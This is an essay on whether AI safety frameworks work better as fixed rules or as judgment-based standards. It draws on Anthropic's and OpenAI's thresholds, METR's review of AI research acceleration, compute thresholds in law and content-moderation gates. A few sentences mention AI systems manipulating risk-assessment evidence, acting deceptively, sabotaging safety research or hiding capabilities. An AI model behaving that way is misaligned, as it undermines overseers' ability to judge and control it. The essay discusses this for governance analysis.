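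Nine months after dropping the implied pause, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reported. No rule required the pause, but the company had made clear in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. This counts against the prediction that a company without a binding commitment would never hold back. But the pause covers general release rather than development, and Amodei still calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable". The company can also presumably end the pause as freely as it began it.

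One goal in the safety roadmap shows another way to handle expiry. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself a deadline of 1 January 2027 to build an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal on 6 October and removed it from the roadmap two weeks later. The goal compared the method with whatever the outsiders could do at the time, so Anthropic did not have to guess in February how good jailbreaks would be by autumn. Such a goal is meant to expire, so its early removal does not mean it failed.

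### The same pattern at OpenAI

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it sixteen months later, in April 2025, the same interval as between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Under the first framework, OpenAI graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk and would deploy only those graded medium or below with safeguards in place. In the second, it kept only the top two grades and required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It also dropped persuasion, one of the original four areas, from the framework and left it to other policies.

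OpenAI also moved from a fixed grade toward a judgment. Its second framework treats competition much as Anthropic's does. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it first confirms that the risks have changed and publicly announces the adjustment.

The resemblance between the two companies is only modest evidence that AI criteria go out of date at some natural rate, because OpenAI adopted its framework within a few months of Anthropic's and each company follows the other's policies closely. Some of the resemblance may come from copying, which Eric Posner discusses among lawmakers. Still, both companies kept some form of capability threshold while making their conditions for release less exact, as one would expect if naming a danger is easier than saying in advance what would make it acceptable.

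### Letting machines write the rules

AI may also make rules much easier to write. *The Death of Rules and Standards* (Casey and Niblett, 2017) argues that prediction software will make the choice between rules and standards obsolete. Lawmakers would state a general goal, such as road safety. Software would calculate what the goal requires in each situation and send people a specific instruction before they act, which the paper calls a microdirective. For example, a driver might see a speed limit calculated for the road, the weather and the car. The instruction would be as clear as a rule and fit the circumstances as well as a good case-by-case judgment, and the software would keep updating it.

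The specification cost would fall, so criterion lifetime would matter much less. At two flagship models a year, the $3 million rule had to last three years to be worth writing. If AI cut the cost of writing it to $300,000, the rule would have to last only about three and a half months. Even the wordings of Anthropic's research threshold lasted longer than that on average.

But the same software could help reviewers too. If it also cut the cost of each judgment by 90%, from $500,000 to $50,000, the rule would again have to last three years. Cheaper analysis favours rules only if it reduces the cost of writing them by more than it reduces the cost of judging cases and predicting the judges' decisions.

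AI has already made some of the work of updating criteria easier. Anthropic met its jailbreak goal with an automated system, which it compared with the results of bug bounties held between April and September 2026. A company with such a system can rerun its tests on each new model and replace those that have become too easy. Learning which test results mean that people are in danger will be much harder. Traffic software could learn from millions of ordinary accidents, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a cut-off. For biological risk, some of the evidence has to come from trials with people working in laboratories, which faster software does little to shorten.

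Constant updating also makes it harder to plan ahead, which matters more for AI developers than for drivers. A driver can respond to a new speed limit within seconds, but a developer may spend months training a model, and its engineers choose the data and safeguards early on. If software recalculates the cut-off every week, the engineers have to guess what it will be when the model is finished, which is the uncertainty a rule was supposed to remove. Freezing the cut-off when training begins would solve this, but the cut-off could then go out of date before the release.

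People would also need to trust the software. In its August risk report, Anthropic included a review by its own model, Claude, of one of its risk assessments. Such a review may well catch mistakes, but the company also warns in its policy that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind risk assessments, and that capable ones might manipulate the evidence. If a model closely related to the one being considered for deployment calculated a cut-off, someone else would need to check it carefully, which would add back some of the work the software saved.

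Above all, somebody still has to choose the goal. Casey and Niblett leave that to lawmakers, but "road safety" is not precise enough for a computer. Cars are safest when they don't move, so the software needs a figure for how much delay is worth accepting to prevent one death. At the biological weapons gate, software might estimate that a release would raise the yearly chance of a major attack by one in a million and also speed up vaccine research by several months. Updating both estimates every hour would not settle whether that tradeoff is acceptable. A company would have to decide how much added risk to accept for a given benefit, and writing that decision down before development began would create a rule.

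## Whether written thresholds are predictable in practice

A threshold written in advance can guide engineers only if they can tell from it which models will pass. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, similarly sorts laws by whether someone with good legal advice can tell beforehand if an act is legal. One way to test this is to give the threshold and the same evidence to two informed readers, one who wants the model released and one who doesn't. If they agree on whether the model has crossed the threshold, it is working as a rule.

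Whether two readers agree that a model has crossed a threshold depends on how close the model is to it, as well as on the wording. If each reader independently has a probability *p* of concluding that it has crossed, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². When the model is obviously too weak and *p* is 2%, they agree 96% of the time. At 30% they agree 58% of the time, and at 50% they agree half the time. Speed limits are predictable because radar is accurate and few drivers are within a mile per hour of the limit. A capability threshold may be just as predictable for years, while every model is far below it, and then become unpredictable as models get close, which is when the people deciding on deployment most want an answer.

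### The zone of ambiguity

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that its pre-set capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Models had clearly approached some of the thresholds, but the company couldn't tell whether they had passed them. It used the term "zone of ambiguity" for the biological case, where the threshold is whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training.

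Once its models passed the quick biology tests, those tests could no longer show that the risk was low. They couldn't show that it was high either, because answering questions about a pathogen is much easier than growing one. In terms of the test above, passing them could raise *p* from near zero to somewhere in the middle, but no further.

The laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and newer models had made it out of date by the time it ended. A slow trial can still warn of a danger, because if last year's model helps novices a lot, this year's probably does too. But a finding of no benefit is little evidence about a stronger successor, so it can hardly justify clearing the current model for deployment.

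The company switched on its stricter safeguards anyway, as a precaution. An engineer who knew that the company tended to take such precautions could have predicted the outcome better than one who had only studied the threshold, because people can agree that a danger can't be ruled out even when they can't agree that it exists. Similarly, OpenAI treats GPT‑5.3‑Codex as having High capability in cybersecurity, while saying in the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it lacks "definitive evidence" that the model reaches the High threshold.

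Anthropic decided what it would do by taking a precautionary approach. The company had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other developers and governments to act, but precaution helped less with that.

More detailed wording helps only up to a point. In February 2026 the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapon also used the phrase "significantly help". Anthropic's threshold now requires that the model enable a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs to do work that, with only the best AI models of 2023, would require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon must also be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Two readers are now much more likely to interpret the threshold the same way, but they may still disagree about whether a model meets it, because nobody can responsibly give a team the model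 and see whether it manages to build the weapon.

### Twice the old rate of progress

The threshold for automated AI research contains more numbers than the biological thresholds, but it is not necessarily easier to apply. Anthropic's February wording, two years of progress compressed into one, could refer to AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity, and the threshold differs greatly between the two readings.

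The current policy gives an example. In a normal year, computing power might triple and algorithms might become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would mean fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in one year, an improvement that would normally take three.

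Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that better algorithms come partly from researchers' labor and partly from the computing power they use for experiments. If the two matter about equally and experiments don't speed up, tripling the pace of algorithmic improvement takes about nine times as much labor. Cotra allows for a speedup of two to three times, which gives a range of four to nine times as much labor. A company therefore crossed the line under one reading of the February text when its researchers became twice as productive, but under the reading Anthropic confirmed in April, they might have to become four to nine times as productive.

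The threshold's current wording, from July, requires progress at twice both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI helped much. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even faster progress. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

METR then came close to running the two-reader test. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers. METR also read the private version of the August risk report. Anthropic said in the public version that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two. Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. It thought this estimate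 was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But people with much the same evidence could give only tentative answers on whether those models had crossed the threshold.

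The October figures were also hard to interpret. Most of METR's team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but the team would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Its main calculation, which used an index combining many benchmarks, gave 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. Whether improvement appears to have crossed a threshold of two therefore depends on which assumptions are used.

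The cause of the increase was also uncertain. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of it, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that much of the redacted evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations".

Other outsiders could not attempt the test, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The answer also depends on which models a reader can see. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at public models could argue that there had been a single jump and otherwise no change of pace, but that argument fails once the unreleased models are included.

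Within nine days in November, people applied the threshold in several ways:

| Date | Source | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November | Anthropic's amended stock market filing | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review | The models of 15 July had plausibly crossed it |
| 6 November | Cotra, from METR's public findings up to October | It looks as if the threshold has already been crossed |
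| 9 November | Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Anthropic's second amended filing | The company has met it |

Cotra works at METR but was writing personally, and had neither worked on the assessment nor seen the redacted parts.

Zinner points out that the last two rows can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because the system card is about one model and the filing is about where the company expects its research to go. Counting expectations makes the outcome harder for others to predict. METR could check figures on past progress, but a determination based on forecasts depends on which future models Anthropic has in mind and how good it thinks they will be. The filing doesn't specify either, and METR says it wasn't allowed to share forecasts for future models.

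The consequences of the determination are also unclear. The duty to get an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report applies to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as those that Anthropic concludes have crossed the research threshold. One could argue that the company has met the threshold, so the duty now applies, or that no current model has crossed it, so there is nothing to review. The company's promise to delay if it is clearly ahead of its rivals uses the same term but also covers models it "will imminently develop". In the filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

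An outsider cannot strictly say that Anthropic crossed the threshold before 10 November, because under the policy the threshold is met "if we determine" that one of its conditions holds. Cotra and METR could argue that Anthropic should have made that determination earlier, which is how people argue about a standard. Although the threshold included numbers and looked like a rule, it worked as a standard because it left the choice of baseline, evidence and forecast to whoever applied it.

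Naming a factor of two was still more useful than writing "acceptable risk", because it let METR object to the specific claim of "less than two". The threshold's other condition, a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, is fairly easy to judge for now. The Mythos 5.2 system card says that the model doesn't seem close. In June METR (2026) tried an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The tasks were too few and too easy to show the model's limits, but with some background information from Anthropic, METR judged that it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Informed readers can agree about a model that is far below the threshold. That may not last. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities are also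 getting harder to measure.

### When a company's own words become law

Unclear wording in a voluntary policy leads to arguments, and in California it can also lead to a lawsuit. Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks and follow them. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, including a failure to follow the framework.

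*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's law, attributes the law's reliance on companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them to the companies' greater technical expertise. The law also gives government bodies powers to check what the companies disclose. The report treats the level of detail in these frameworks as a choice California still has to make. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

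The law penalizes a company for breaking a promise but lets the company choose what to promise. A developer that writes "no release above 70 on test Y" has clearly broken its promise if it releases a model that scores 71. The wording "we will apply appropriate safeguards" carries much less legal risk, so a cautious lawyer will prefer it. Courts partly remedy this in contract cases by reading an unclear term against the party that wrote it. If they did the same with safety frameworks, vague drafting would be less attractive.

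A company can also choose which of its documents is legally binding. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and uses "catastrophic risk" there in its ordinary meaning. It addresses California's definition, which sets numerical thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, in separate compliance frameworks. Presumably the state would enforce those frameworks, and the research threshold that caused so much argument in November may not be legally binding.

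### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law when it was only weeks old. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that OpenAI had launched as High capability in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported in February that OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

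OpenAI replied that this was a misreading. In its view, a model needs the extra safeguards only if high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for a long time), a phrase Fortune quotes from the safety report OpenAI published with the model. But OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in that report.

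Both sides accepted that OpenAI was treating the model as High. They disagreed about whether a clause had one condition or two, a question that required no measurement. More careful drafting could have removed the ambiguity with little effort. Anthropic's problem is different because it involves waiting for a laboratory trial, which drafting cannot speed up.

OpenAI explained the clause when it released the model, after its engineers had built the safeguards, so on this point the framework worked as a standard. The company may have meant this reading all along, but an outsider couldn't have relied on it.

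If the second condition is long-range autonomy, as OpenAI reads it, somebody still has to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex has it. The OpenAI system card describes the model as able to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". A long task under a user's supervision may well fall short of long-range autonomy, but two readers could easily draw the line in different places.

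The framework led to another argument in July, after OpenAI lost control of events involving an unreleased model. The argument was over whether the model had reached Critical, the highest level, at which the company must have safeguards in place before it continues development. Fortune (2026) quoted Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode AI, who thought it looked "awfully like" the model had met the Critical criteria for cybersecurity. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project said that a "plain reading" led to the same conclusion. Both work for groups that press AI companies on safety, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a clear threshold than it would be if one of them had wanted the answer to be no.

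### How people behave when the line is unclear

Legal scholars have observed rules turning into standards, usually through exceptions. In Korobkin's example, a speed limit of 65 miles per hour is still a rule if courts occasionally excuse a driver who was swerving around another car or taking a sick friend to the hospital. If judges excuse speeding often and unpredictably, people can no longer tell what the limit is, and it has become a standard. No one granted an exception to Anthropic's research threshold, but it became a standard when applied as written because every term in it called for a judgment.

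Korobkin also describes an economic model of litigation that suggests caution about all these cases. Going to court is expensive, so two sides do it only when they predict different outcomes. Clear law therefore produces few disputes, and those come from its least clear parts. The same is probably true of frontier safety frameworks. People rarely write articles about a model that is plainly below every threshold, or about a deadline that a company met. The cases here show that thresholds can be unpredictable near the line, but not how often they are.

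Economists usually assume that people respond rationally to the law. Korobkin relaxes this assumption and considers how known errors of judgment might affect rules and standards differently. One such error is self-serving bias, the tendency to find the reading that suits oneself more convincing. Vague wording leaves more room for this bias. Anthropic's August report is consistent with this bias, since the public version was more reassuring than the private one, but a wish to keep its figures secret could also explain the difference. In its November determination, by contrast, Anthropic declared the threshold met although its newest released model had not met it, perhaps because companies that understate a risk to investors can get into serious legal trouble.

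Hindsight bias makes the warning signs look obvious once an attack has happened, so a court may decide that any careful developer would have seen them. This is more of a danger under "reasonable care" than under a numerical cut-off, where the result is the same before and after the attack. Hindsight shouldn't much affect a reviewer at a gate, who decides before any harm, but it would matter to a developer trying to predict what a court will later think of the reviewer's decision.

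Korobkin's third category is bounded rationality, the limits on how much people can take in and work out. It counts against complicated rules as well as vague standards. The threshold for new weapons now has footnotes on the team's budget and degrees, the number of specialists, and the year of the AI models used for comparison. An engineer who forgets one of these may misapply the threshold. The reports that apply the thresholds are also long. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomes Anthropic's openness but notes that it means reading another 186 pages every so often.

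Some standards are easier to predict than a complicated rule. Korobkin imagines a manufacturer that wants to put a by-product in a landfill near houses. If the law allows disposal "where reasonable", the manufacturer may have to study the health risks, the neighborhood and the cost of alternatives. If the law requires only what others in the business do, it can look at its competitors. An AI developer could borrow this idea by promising in its safety framework that its filters will be at least as strong as those of the other leading developers. Its engineers could learn much of what that requires, as long as the others publish enough about their filters. But if every company waits for the rest, they can all meet the standard with poor filters.

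A company that wants a numerical threshold to be more predictable can also settle the method in advance. For the research threshold, Anthropic could name the benchmark index, the baseline period and the models to include, and state which figure counts when the estimate is uncertain. The choice of figure can decide the outcome. If Anthropic had adopted METR's main October calculation, the central estimate of 1.9 and the lower bound of 1.5 would have been below the threshold, but the upper bound of 2.8 would have been well above it. Readers required to use the upper bound would agree that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. However, the index is made up of well-specified tasks, and much of the work of AI research, such as deciding which experiment is worth running, is not well specified.

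## How often fixed lines and judges misclassify

If the limit is 70 and a model scores 71, two readers can agree that it is over the limit and still be wrong to hold it back.

Deployment rules rely on proxies because nobody can measure the risk itself. Like Schauer's "No dogs" sign, most cut-offs are both over-inclusive, holding back some harmless models, and under-inclusive, letting through some dangerous ones. Moving the cut-off usually reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other.

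### What each mistake costs

Suppose a company considers 100 proposed expansions in a year, such as new groups of users or permission to place orders. *D* of them are dangerous and *S* are safe. If the gate lets through a share *u* of the dangerous ones and holds back a share *o* of the safe ones, its mistakes cost

D·u·H + S·o·B,

where *H* is the harm from a dangerous expansion that goes ahead and *B* is the benefit lost when a safe one doesn't. The next table uses invented figures: 10 expansions are dangerous and 90 are safe, *H* is $50 million and *B* is $2 million.

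| | Dangerous, let through | Safe, held back | All mistakes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed line | 2 | 18 | 20 | $136m |
| Reviewer | 3 | 9 | 12 | $168m |
| Same line a year later | 5 | 14 | 19 | $278m |

In the first year, the fixed line makes more mistakes than the reviewer but does less damage, because most of its mistakes are the less harmful kind. Its total damage stays lower as long as *H* is more than nine times *B*.

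During the year, developers find ways to build dangerous models that score low on the test, so the proxy drifts away from the risk. The line now makes one fewer mistake than before, but its mistakes cost twice as much. A reviewer who is still as good as last year makes fewer mistakes of both kinds, so no ratio of *H* to *B* would favor the line. A reviewer who relies on last year's decisions may drift too. At the earlier figure of $500,000 per judgment, 100 reviews cost $50 million. Including that cost widens the line's lead in the first year, but the reviewer is still cheaper after the drift.

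The company could lower the cut-off. Suppose the new cut-off again misses only two dangerous expansions but holds back 40 safe ones. The cost falls to $180 million, which is still more than the reviewer's mistakes cost. How much a lower cut-off helps depends on what went wrong. Lowering it by ten points fixes the problem if every dangerous model now scores ten points lower than it used to. But if the scores no longer have much to do with danger, no cut-off will separate the dangerous models from the safe ones.

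### Whether judges make fewer mistakes

A detailed rule can make fewer mistakes than a hasty judge. Kaplow argues that a rule may well be more accurate than a judge if people use it often, because its author can then justify the work of refining it, whereas a judge may put little effort into a single case.

In the example, suppose that $5 million of extra work on the test would let the line clear eight more safe expansions per 100 uses. The improvement is worth $16 million if the company uses the line 100 times, but only $1.6 million if it uses the line ten times. Spread over 100 judgments, the same $5 million would give each reviewer $50,000 for further study, which may not buy much insight into biology. Kaplow's argument is therefore strongest for routine expansions and weaker for a new flagship model, where a company may write sixty pages about one decision and the rule may expire before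 anyone finishes refining it.

Judgment also causes errors. Diver distinguishes misspecification, where whoever writes a rule draws the line in the wrong place, from misapplication, where people misread a vague criterion. Making the criterion clearer may only replace some misreadings with badly placed lines.

His account of American bank licensing shows how much judgments can vary. The Comptroller of the Currency, who charters national banks, decided applications by weighing general factors such as a bank's earning prospects and its community's needs. In 1980 a Senate committee criticized how often the Comptroller's reviewers disagreed and found that several of their economic forecasts had been far off. The office approved 18% of applications in 1967, 66% in 1973, 45% in 1977 and 88% in 1980. Policy and the economy changed over those years, so the swings don't measure error, but an applicant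 rejected in 1967 might have been approved in 1973 with much the same plan.

Diver nonetheless defended the vague criteria because a new bank's effects depend on many local facts and the office received only about 120 applications a year. He also thought licensing criteria serve mainly to predict how an applicant will turn out, not to change its behavior. This last reason is weaker at a deployment gate, where the criteria can also affect how engineers build the model.

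### Why no wording avoids both errors

Diver's three qualities of a rule (transparency, accessibility and congruence) conflict with one another. He suggested measuring them by asking a sample of people to apply a rule to imaginary cases. The share of answers that match what the rule's author wanted would measure congruence, the share of respondents who agree with one another would measure transparency, and the time or money they spend answering would measure accessibility.

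The qualities conflict, as in Diver's three pilot rules, because risk depends on many facts. Adding a fact to a rule brings the answers closer to the rule's purpose but makes them slower to work out. If the rule leaves the facts to its readers, as "unreasonable risk" does, they will reach different answers, so some of those answers will miss the purpose too.

A crude proxy may still be the best available. When the Federal Aviation Administration set the retirement age for airline pilots at 60 in 1959, it conceded that the data did not support any particular age. Congress ordered a medical study in 1979, and the study panel found no convincing medical evidence for 60 or any other age. The panel still recommended keeping the rule because no test it examined predicted a pilot's decline well enough to replace age.

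By 1983 both kinds of mistake had become more serious. Between 500 and 1,000 airline pilots were turning 60 each year, and training a new pilot cost an estimated $250,000. But screening pilots individually would also have entrusted more passengers to older pilots with problems that no test could detect. Diver found these considerations hard to balance and thought even a modest saving in hearings and paperwork justified keeping the rule. A high error rate is therefore an argument against a fixed line only if another method would do better.

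### Training compute as a proxy

AI laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, much as aviation law uses age. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set the line at 10^26, and later state laws have used that figure too. Developers can still release models that cross these lines, but the European law imposes additional obligations on them, and the American order required them to report.

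*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes training compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Each step can add errors. If compute sorted models correctly by capability 90% of the time, capability sorted them correctly by risk 90% of the time, and the errors were independent, compute would sort them correctly by risk 82% of the time.

The two governments allowed for this differently. The American order set a separate, lower line of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but its interim definition for other models depended on the 10^26 line alone. The European law lets the Commission designate a model below the European line if the model's capabilities are equivalent, and change the line as technology improves.

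The compute threshold needs changing because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, for example by filtering training data better (Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*). The exact rate is uncertain, and *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates from threefold to sixtyfold per year. Several are near the low end, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three of roughly three- to fourfold, including one by Amodei. The highest comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, where the weighted average across capability levels is about sixtyfold and the median about sixteenfold.

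The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Some cover only the first and largest stage of training. Others include gains from later stages and from distillation, which is training a model on a better model's outputs. The table shows what each rate would mean for a capability that takes 10^26 operations today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
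|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

At every rate, a model with this capability falls below a 10^26 line almost immediately and below the European line within about two years. If that capability is dangerous, a fixed line quickly becomes under-inclusive.

The same line can also become over-inclusive. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train the most advanced language models has been growing fivefold a year. At that rate, a line drawn at the frontier will be at one twenty-fifth of the frontier two years later, and it may cover many models that are no longer considered advanced.

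A law aimed at a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a weapon, has to lower its threshold as a model with that ability takes fewer resources to build, while a law aimed at the unstudied abilities of the newest models has to raise its threshold as the frontier advances.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, went from guarding against under-inclusion to guarding against over-inclusion within a few months. The May version covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* one likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that many. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, the final version covered only models that used more than 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million to train. An agency could have reset the number of operations from 2027, but changing the cost floor would have required a new law.

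### When moving the number does not help

Lowering the line every few months could deal with cheaper training, but not with training compute becoming a poor guide to capability. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons before it answers and does better on many tasks when it has more time. The smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics, even though it almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*.

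*Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing legal regimes that use compute thresholds and finds that none attaches an obligation to inference, the computing a model does while answering. Inference has also been getting cheaper. According to estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025), the price of a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about three to a thousand per year, depending on the task and the level. A user can therefore buy more reasoning from the same model each year, while its training compute stays the same.

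*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that distillation can keep a capable model under the compute threshold, and that fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. It quotes the researcher Hooker, who calls hard-coded compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Even counting operations takes some judgment. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the count should include compute used to generate synthetic training data, or compute used in the part of a training run that failed and had to be restarted. A regulator can answer these questions but will have to revisit the answers as methods change, and two states may reach different answers.

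### A first filter, or a different target

Compute has practical advantages that no other proxy for capability yet matches. Developers can estimate it before training starts, so they know early whether a law will apply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so a high compute threshold places little burden on anyone else. Such a threshold can also trigger an audit before the run begins. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts that any threshold is imperfect, because most risks vary continuously, and describes useful thresholds as compromises between what ought to draw scrutiny and what people can measure.

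These are good reasons to use compute to choose which models get a closer look, but they are weaker support for letting it decide a release. If compute only triggers a review, a wrongly included model is reviewed unnecessarily rather than kept from launching. *Beyond Training* similarly describes compute as a useful first screen for highly capable models, but not a way to govern what happens after training.

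A filter can still be expensive if it misses dangerous cases. In the example with 100 expansions, a filter that exempts 60 of them from review saves $30 million. If one of the 60 is dangerous, reviewers would have had a 70% chance of catching it and preventing $50 million of harm, so exempting it loses the company $35 million on average. A company should therefore set its filter low enough to send many harmless cases to review, and it needs some way to review cases that fall below the filter. The European Commission's power to designate smaller models serves that purpose.

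Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their law would apply to any developer that spends more than a set amount per year on AI research and development, or on compute. It would cover o1-mini, whatever its training compute, because OpenAI made it. It could also cover activities that aren't specific to one model, such as how a company protects its research secrets or watches for staff who might sabotage safety systems. Lawmakers already regulate banks and insurers this way because those companies' products change quickly.

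Annual spending is also a proxy. A large company's translation model may be harmless, and a small company may find a cheap way to build something dangerous. Spending probably goes out of date more slowly than training compute, since a new algorithm doesn't immediately change which companies have billions to spend. But dangerous abilities may not stay with those companies for long. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. Even if a spending threshold picks the right companies, somebody still has to set a cut-off or make a judgment at each gate to decide which of their models to release.

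### A numerical gate for content moderation

Hardly anyone has published error figures for a gate on AI autonomy. O'Herlihy and Català, who both work at the online forum Reddit, come close in *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026). They studied which Reddit communities, each with its own written rules, could let an AI model approve or remove posts without a person checking.

A second AI model audited each decision. It judged whether the written rules could support the decision, and whether they could equally have supported the opposite one. A community qualified for automation if it met three conditions:

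- The rules supported at least 90% of the decisions.
- No more than 15% of the decisions were ambiguous, meaning that the rules could have supported either outcome.
- The auditor had examined at least 25 decisions.

O'Herlihy and Català applied this gate to 109,186 past decisions in 270 communities. Lowering the first cut-off from 90% to 85% admitted no additional communities, because the limit on ambiguity already excluded every community that the change might have let in. The gate allowed automation of 78.6% of decisions and sent the rest to people.

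The rules failed to support 5.66% of all decisions and 2.72% of decisions in the communities that qualified. The study reports this as a 64.9% reduction in risk, but the reduction is about 52%. It also reports that 77.4% of communities qualified, but classes only 165 of the 270, or 61%, as having earned autonomy.

The gate sent about 23,400 decisions to people. If the two error rates are right and cover the same decisions, roughly 3,800 of these were unsupported and 19,500 were fine. The gate therefore caught about 62% of the unsupported decisions and held back about five good ones for each one it caught. That is reasonable if a person can check a post in seconds, but not if each check takes as much work as a safety review.

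A further experiment suggests that a community could pass the gate by explaining its rules in more detail. The auditor examined the same 37,286 decisions from AskReddit, a large community, under three versions of its rules. With only the rules' titles, 18.2% of decisions were ambiguous, which is over the limit. Adding short descriptions and examples reduced this to 8.8%, and using the full text with exceptions reduced it to 7.4%. In Diver's terms, the short descriptions and examples made the rules much more transparent, and the full text made them only slightly more so.

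The results are tentative. Nobody has used the gate on live decisions. O'Herlihy and Català chose the cut-offs after seeing how different ones performed on the same data, so the cut-offs may do worse on new cases. The comparison with human judgment covered only 30 cases. A decision that the rules support may still be bad if the rules are bad.

### Inspectors who choose where to look

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) tested discretion more directly, through a field experiment with an Indian environmental regulator whose officials normally chose which industrial plants to inspect. For one group of plants, the researchers doubled the inspection rate and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random.

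The extra inspections improved compliance only slightly and found fewer extreme violators than the inspections officials chose themselves. Duflo and colleagues then used the data to model how the regulator selects plants. They found that half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those the officials expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In simulations, inspections that officials chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

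This is good evidence that the officials knew something useful, but random assignment is a very weak baseline. The experiment didn't test a rule such as "inspect the plants with the worst readings last year", which might have done much better than chance. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator's information was poor and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. In addition, the officials were choosing which plants to inspect, which is easier than deciding whether a plant is safe enough to run.

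At Reddit, a numerical rule determined which decisions people should check, whereas in India people chose which plants to check. A company could combine these approaches by reviewing every expansion above a fixed threshold and letting its reviewers pick others that worry them.

The random visits also let the economists see how good the officials' choices were. A company could similarly send a few randomly chosen expansions that pass its line to a full review. In the invented example, the line after a year lets through 81 expansions, five of them dangerous. Reviewing ten of the 81 at random would cost $5 million and would include at least one dangerous expansion about half the time. Without such a check, the company would probably hear from disappointed customers about the 14 safe expansions it had held back long before it learned about the five dangerous ones.

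## Evading a line and influencing a judge

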